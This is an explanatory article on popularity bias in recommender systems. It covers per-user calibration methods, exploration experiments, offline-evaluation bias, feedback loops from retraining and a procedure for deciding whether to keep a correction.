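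Matching each user's appetite for popular items serves users most directly. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* argues for this approach, and *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) found in offline tests that popularity bias affects people like Ben the most. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes a study by Lesota and colleagues in which people perceived differences in popularity bias between algorithms when the bias meant a mismatch with their own habits. Schirmer and colleagues add the commercial argument that platforms care about users' experience, whereas small producers have little power to demand change.

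The best argument for more equal exposure is that it could help producers and items that nobody has had a chance to judge, but strict equality looks like a bad idea. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16% and barely diversify what people watch, presumably because viewers would ignore most of the recommendations. Recommending by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less diverse. These estimates come from a model of viewers' choices, not from actually changing the recommender.

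A milder version reserves some places for new and tail items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test would have missed most of the benefit, because both groups of users share one catalogue and a video that becomes a hit thanks to the test group also reaches the control group. The study therefore split the videos as well as the users, for example giving 5% of users access to only 5% of the catalogue.

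Once a video had collected enough positive interactions, it lost its reserved places and had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the high thresholds (10,000, 1 million and 10 million further positive interactions) in the test group than in the control group. Evidently, many good videos had only needed to be shown to some users first. Exploration can also reduce engagement very little. When *Online Matching* (2023) explored a pool of roughly ten million fresh videos in this way, user engagement fell by 0.05%.

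### When popularity is a sign of quality

People choose popular items partly because many of them are good. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) found that more popular items had higher average ratings in many datasets. This doesn't prove that they are better, since people mostly rate things they expected to like. The paper attributes popularity to an item's quality, which is stable, and to conformity, which follows recent clicks. A good correction would remove only the effect of conformity.

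Popularity can also save users effort. In the theoretical model of *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), exploring less popular items takes effort, and some popularity bias gives the highest average quality. The best amount depends on how much effort exploring takes. With too much bias, items that become popular early by luck tend to stay popular. In a music experiment that the paper discusses, showing people how often others had downloaded each song kept the best songs from reliably becoming the most popular.

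Whether a correction is worth keeping also depends on what users value. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) considers users who care only about quality but can't see it in advance, so they use popularity as a clue. A recommender that treats their clicks as evidence of quality significantly harms them. The same recommender may serve users reasonably well if they enjoy popularity for its own sake, such as when they want to watch what their friends are watching.

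A correction shouldn't simply eliminate the effect of popularity. A developer can check whether the promoted items deserve their places by comparing how often people choose and finish them after seeing them.

### Adjusting to each user's taste

Schirmer and colleagues built a method, SPREE, for the per-user target. It changes a recommender's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) without retraining it:

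1. Run the recommender on artificial histories made up only of popular items, then on others made up only of niche items. The difference between the average activations gives a direction, *v*, that points from popular to niche.
2. For each user, find the share of their history that is no more popular than the median recommended item, and subtract 0.5. A positive result means that the recommendations are too popular.
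3. Train a small regression model, *f*, to predict this result from the activations *x*, and use it to set the size and sign of the change:

$$x^*=x+\lambda\,f(x)\,v$$

If 80% of a user's history is no more popular than the median recommendation, the result is +0.3, and SPREE moves the recommendations towards niche items. If the share is 30%, the result is −0.2, and SPREE moves them towards popular ones. λ controls the overall strength of the shift.

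The tests used SASRec, a conventional recommender, on Tokyo check-ins from the location service Foursquare, two MovieLens datasets and RateBeer beer reviews. The table shows the popularity calibration error (PCE), where lower is better, at the strongest setting that reduced ranking accuracy by at most 10%.

| Data | SASRec | SPREE | Same push towards niche items for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.509 |
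| MovieLens-1M | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.378 |

On RateBeer, SPREE lowered the error from 0.321 to 0.293, and the uniform push made it worse. (With the six levels in the paper's illustration, PCE can't exceed 0.37, so the MovieLens-20M values probably use other levels or another scale. Comparisons within a dataset should still hold.)

The uniform push did badly because SASRec wasn't over-recommending popular items to the average user. On three of the four datasets, it recommended items somewhat less popular than those in users' histories. On Foursquare, the popularity of its recommendations appeared to match users' histories on average, but the error was still 0.210, so individual users' mismatches must have cancelled out.

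LC-Rec, by contrast, filled nearly all its recommendation slots with head items. For a model like that, pushing every user's recommendations towards the tail would probably help many users, but it would still be wrong for Ana. Nobody has tested SPREE on a generative recommender.

SPREE also does little for producers. Schirmer and colleagues expect per-user alignment to benefit them, but the average log popularity of the recommendations stayed the same or rose by up to 4%. SPREE mostly shifted recommendations of popular items from some users to others. A service that wants to help small producers needs a separate target for them.

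### A worked decision on video games

Yin and colleagues' results on Amazon video games show how much of the decision to keep a correction can be based on numbers. The percentages are changes relative to LC-Rec, the uncorrected model.

| Model | HR@10, all | HR@10, tail | MGU@10 | ARP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Rec | 0.0938 | 0.0244 | 0.274 | 151 |
| IFairLRS, weights only | 0.0907 (−3%) | 0.0228 (−7%) | 0.271 | 153 |
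| IFairLRS, with re-ranking | 0.0877 (−6.5%) | 0.0315 (+29%) | 0.145 | 142 |
| Augmentation | 0.0822 (−12%) | 0.0282 (+16%) | 0.121 | 125 |
| Substitution | 0.0683 (−27%) | 0.0311 (+27%) | 0.082 | 112 |
| Ghost | 0.0840 (−10%) | 0.0392 (+61%) | 0.048 | 106 |

Ghost beats Substitution and Augmentation in every column, so no way of weighing these metrics would favour either of them over Ghost. IFairLRS's weights alone can also be ruled out, since they lower both hit rates for a tiny improvement in MGU.

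That leaves LC-Rec, IFairLRS with re-ranking, and Ghost. The choice between them depends on how much a tail hit is worth. If the tail share for games were the same as the one estimated earlier for musical instruments, 3,600 of 10,000 test users would have chosen a tail game. LC-Rec would then find 850 head choices and 88 tail choices, IFairLRS 764 and 113, and Ghost 699 and 141.

Switching from LC-Rec to Ghost loses 151 head hits and gains 53 tail hits, so it pays off if a tail hit is worth at least 2.8 head hits. Switching to IFairLRS instead costs about 3.4 head hits for each tail hit gained. Anyone who values tail hits enough to prefer IFairLRS to LC-Rec should therefore prefer Ghost to both. (If the published tail rate is a share of all users, the break-even values fall to 1.7 and 1.9, and the conclusion is the same.)

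IFairLRS still makes sense for a team with a fixed limit on lost accuracy, such as 8%, or one that can't rebuild its item codes. A team that counts every hit equally should keep LC-Rec.

Yin and colleagues combine the metrics into a single score, which is 0.94 for Ghost, 0.72 for IFairLRS with re-ranking and 0.55 for LC-Rec. They rescale each metric so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average two measures of overall accuracy, two of tail accuracy and two of exposure. Weighting the six measures equally is a value judgement, and adding or removing a weak model would change the other models' scores. The score also doesn't measure how well each model suits users like Ana and Ben, because none of the six measures compares users' recommendations with their own histories.

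### Why offline tests can undervalue niche recommendations

An offline test counts a recommendation as a hit only if the user chose that item in the past, and people mostly choose from what they see. Suppose 60 of 100 users would most enjoy a niche film and the other 40 a blockbuster. The old service showed everyone the blockbuster but showed the niche film to only 10 of the 60. Those 10 chose the niche film, and the other 90 users watched the blockbuster.

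On this log, recommending the blockbuster to everyone scores 90 hits, while a perfect recommender, which gives each user the film they would most enjoy, scores 50. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) reports this kind of reversal in simulations, where missing data sometimes made a popularity-based recommender look better than a perfect personalized one.

Testing on logged data also favours the system that produced the log. *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (2014) explains that a live recommender prompts some of the choices that are later counted as its successes. A follow-up, *Reducing offline evaluation bias of collaborative filtering algorithms* (2015), reduced this advantage by weighting items differently in the test. However, weighting can't show whether users would have chosen items that the old system never showed them.

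Ghost's 10% loss on video games may therefore be partly an artefact of what shoppers had come across on Amazon, but it's impossible to tell how much from the reviews alone. Live results aren't necessarily better than offline ones, either. ReSID's advantage in the tail was far smaller in its live test than in its offline tests.

The largest live test of recommendation quality and concentration gives some reason for optimism. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees, compared two versions of the company's recommender on more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. One version stayed frozen, and the other received every improvement Netflix released in that period.

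The improved version increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but hardly changed viewing of the most niche titles. Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when its estimate of a user's taste is uncertain. A better algorithm can identify a user's taste from less data, but there is still too little data on the most niche titles.

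The test shows that accuracy and breadth can improve together. It also suggests that dividing items only into head and tail is too coarse, because a gain for the tail may go entirely to its most popular items. The test didn't isolate a correction for popularity bias, so it can't show what would be lost by applying one.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

In the earlier retraining example, A's share of the log rose from 50% to 75% because half of the users accepted the recommendation. It would rise to 55% if 10% of users accepted, and to 95% if 90% did. More generally, Han and colleagues showed theoretically that the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the training data comes from users' own choices.

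The most relevant experiment is a simulation in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It put four recommenders through 15 cycles of recommending, choosing and retraining. TIGER and OneRec generate semantic IDs, while SASRec and Mamba4Rec are conventional. The version of OneRec tested had only supervised fine-tuning. In each cycle, a language model simulated each user and picked one of five recommended products. The table gives the Gini coefficient of exposure for 11,924 toys and games.

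| Model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 15 |
|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 |
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. On office products, users' lists stayed more distinct with the generative models. By the last cycle, the average overlap between two users' lists was 0.064 for OneRec and 0.223 for SASRec (two lists of five with one item in common score 0.11). But on toys, the generative models narrowed less partly because their exposure was already far more concentrated than the conventional models' at the start, and it was still the most concentrated at the end.

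The narrowing began in the first tokens. On office products, the ten most common first tokens accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. On toys, larger models narrowed less. OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 129 of its 256 first tokens, compared with 63 for the version with 0.5 billion parameters.

Real feedback loops are probably weaker than this simulated one, because the simulated users had to pick one of the five products and couldn't search, leave or hear about something from a friend. Yang and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and didn't calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour.

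*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five periods with systems that use language models, varying the share of users' real choices in the new data. Recommendations generally moved further towards popular items over time. One of the systems, A-LLMRec, uses a language model to generate recommendations. Its recall fell by up to 6% when all the new MovieLens data consisted of its own recommendations, but rose by 24% when half consisted of films that users had really chosen. Much of that difference may reflect the value of fresh real data, but that is also a good reason to keep collecting it.

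No one has published a measurement of this loop in a deployed generative recommender. In the Netflix test, the continually updated system spread viewing more widely than the frozen one, so updates don't necessarily concentrate viewing.

The feedback loop also makes past consumption a less reliable target, because a model can match a log that its own recommendations have distorted. Developers should keep an older log as a fixed reference, or compare the model's recommendations with choices people made through search.

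### Measured harm and inferred harm

Researchers have measured worse service for people with niche tastes, mostly in offline tests. Generative recommenders miss nearly all the tail items that users later choose, and conventional recommenders' lists match users' histories least closely when those users have niche tastes. The experiments on generative recommenders didn't track users over time, but we can reasonably infer that people with niche tastes enjoy the service less, find fewer new interests or leave.

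Harm to producers is also mostly an inference in this setting. Schirmer and colleagues list lost income for creators, the continued under-representation of female artists and pressure to make whatever the algorithm rewards, but they draw these harms from earlier work and don't measure them. The tests do show a loss of exposure, which plausibly reduces income wherever a platform pays per play.

Ishihara found that a model's output covered a much narrower range of news headlines than readers' choices did. This could matter more for news than for films, because people rely on news to learn about events they wouldn't have looked for. But no reader saw the model's headlines, and Ishihara warns against treating the result as evidence of ideological polarization.

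Evidence from a live news site suggests the opposite. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a two-week study in which an Austrian newspaper introduced content-based personalized recommendations. At the start, when the site recommended its most popular articles, anonymous readers mostly read those. By the end, their reading was less concentrated and closer to that of subscribers. The recommender wasn't generative, and *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* notes that two major public events during the study could have changed what people read. Generative recommenders could plausibly harm news diversity, but nobody has yet observed this among readers.

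### An acceptance procedure

1. **Set the terms before training.** Write down the target, the metrics and the largest acceptable loss in overall accuracy, and save the reference log. A team that chooses its metrics after seeing the results can make almost any correction look worthwhile.

2. **Report results by group.** Divide items into at least a head, a middle and a far tail, and users by their appetite for popular items. For each item group, give the hit rate and the signed gap between its share of recommendations and its share of the reference. For each user group, check whether the recommendations are more or less popular than the users' histories.

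3. **Train with several random seeds and compare the models on the same users.** Li and colleagues used three seeds for their study of rewards, and the loss of hits for items of medium popularity appeared in every run. Their significance test looks only at users for whom exactly one of the two models scored a hit. If the corrected model wins 60 of these users and loses 40, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time between equally good models. The seeds matter separately, because a test on one pair of trained models can't show how much the result would change if the team trained them again.

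4. **Run an online test.** Measure what users see after the final ranking model, since it may undo the correction. Tail exposure should rise without a fall in the rate at which people choose the tail items they see, as happened in HERO's test on 1688. If the aim is to help producers, split the catalogue as well as the users.

5. **Check again after several rounds of retraining.** Keep a small group of users on the old model, as Netflix did, and repeat the group measurements against the saved log. If the head's share has crept back up while MGU against the latest log still looks good, the model is matching its own effects.
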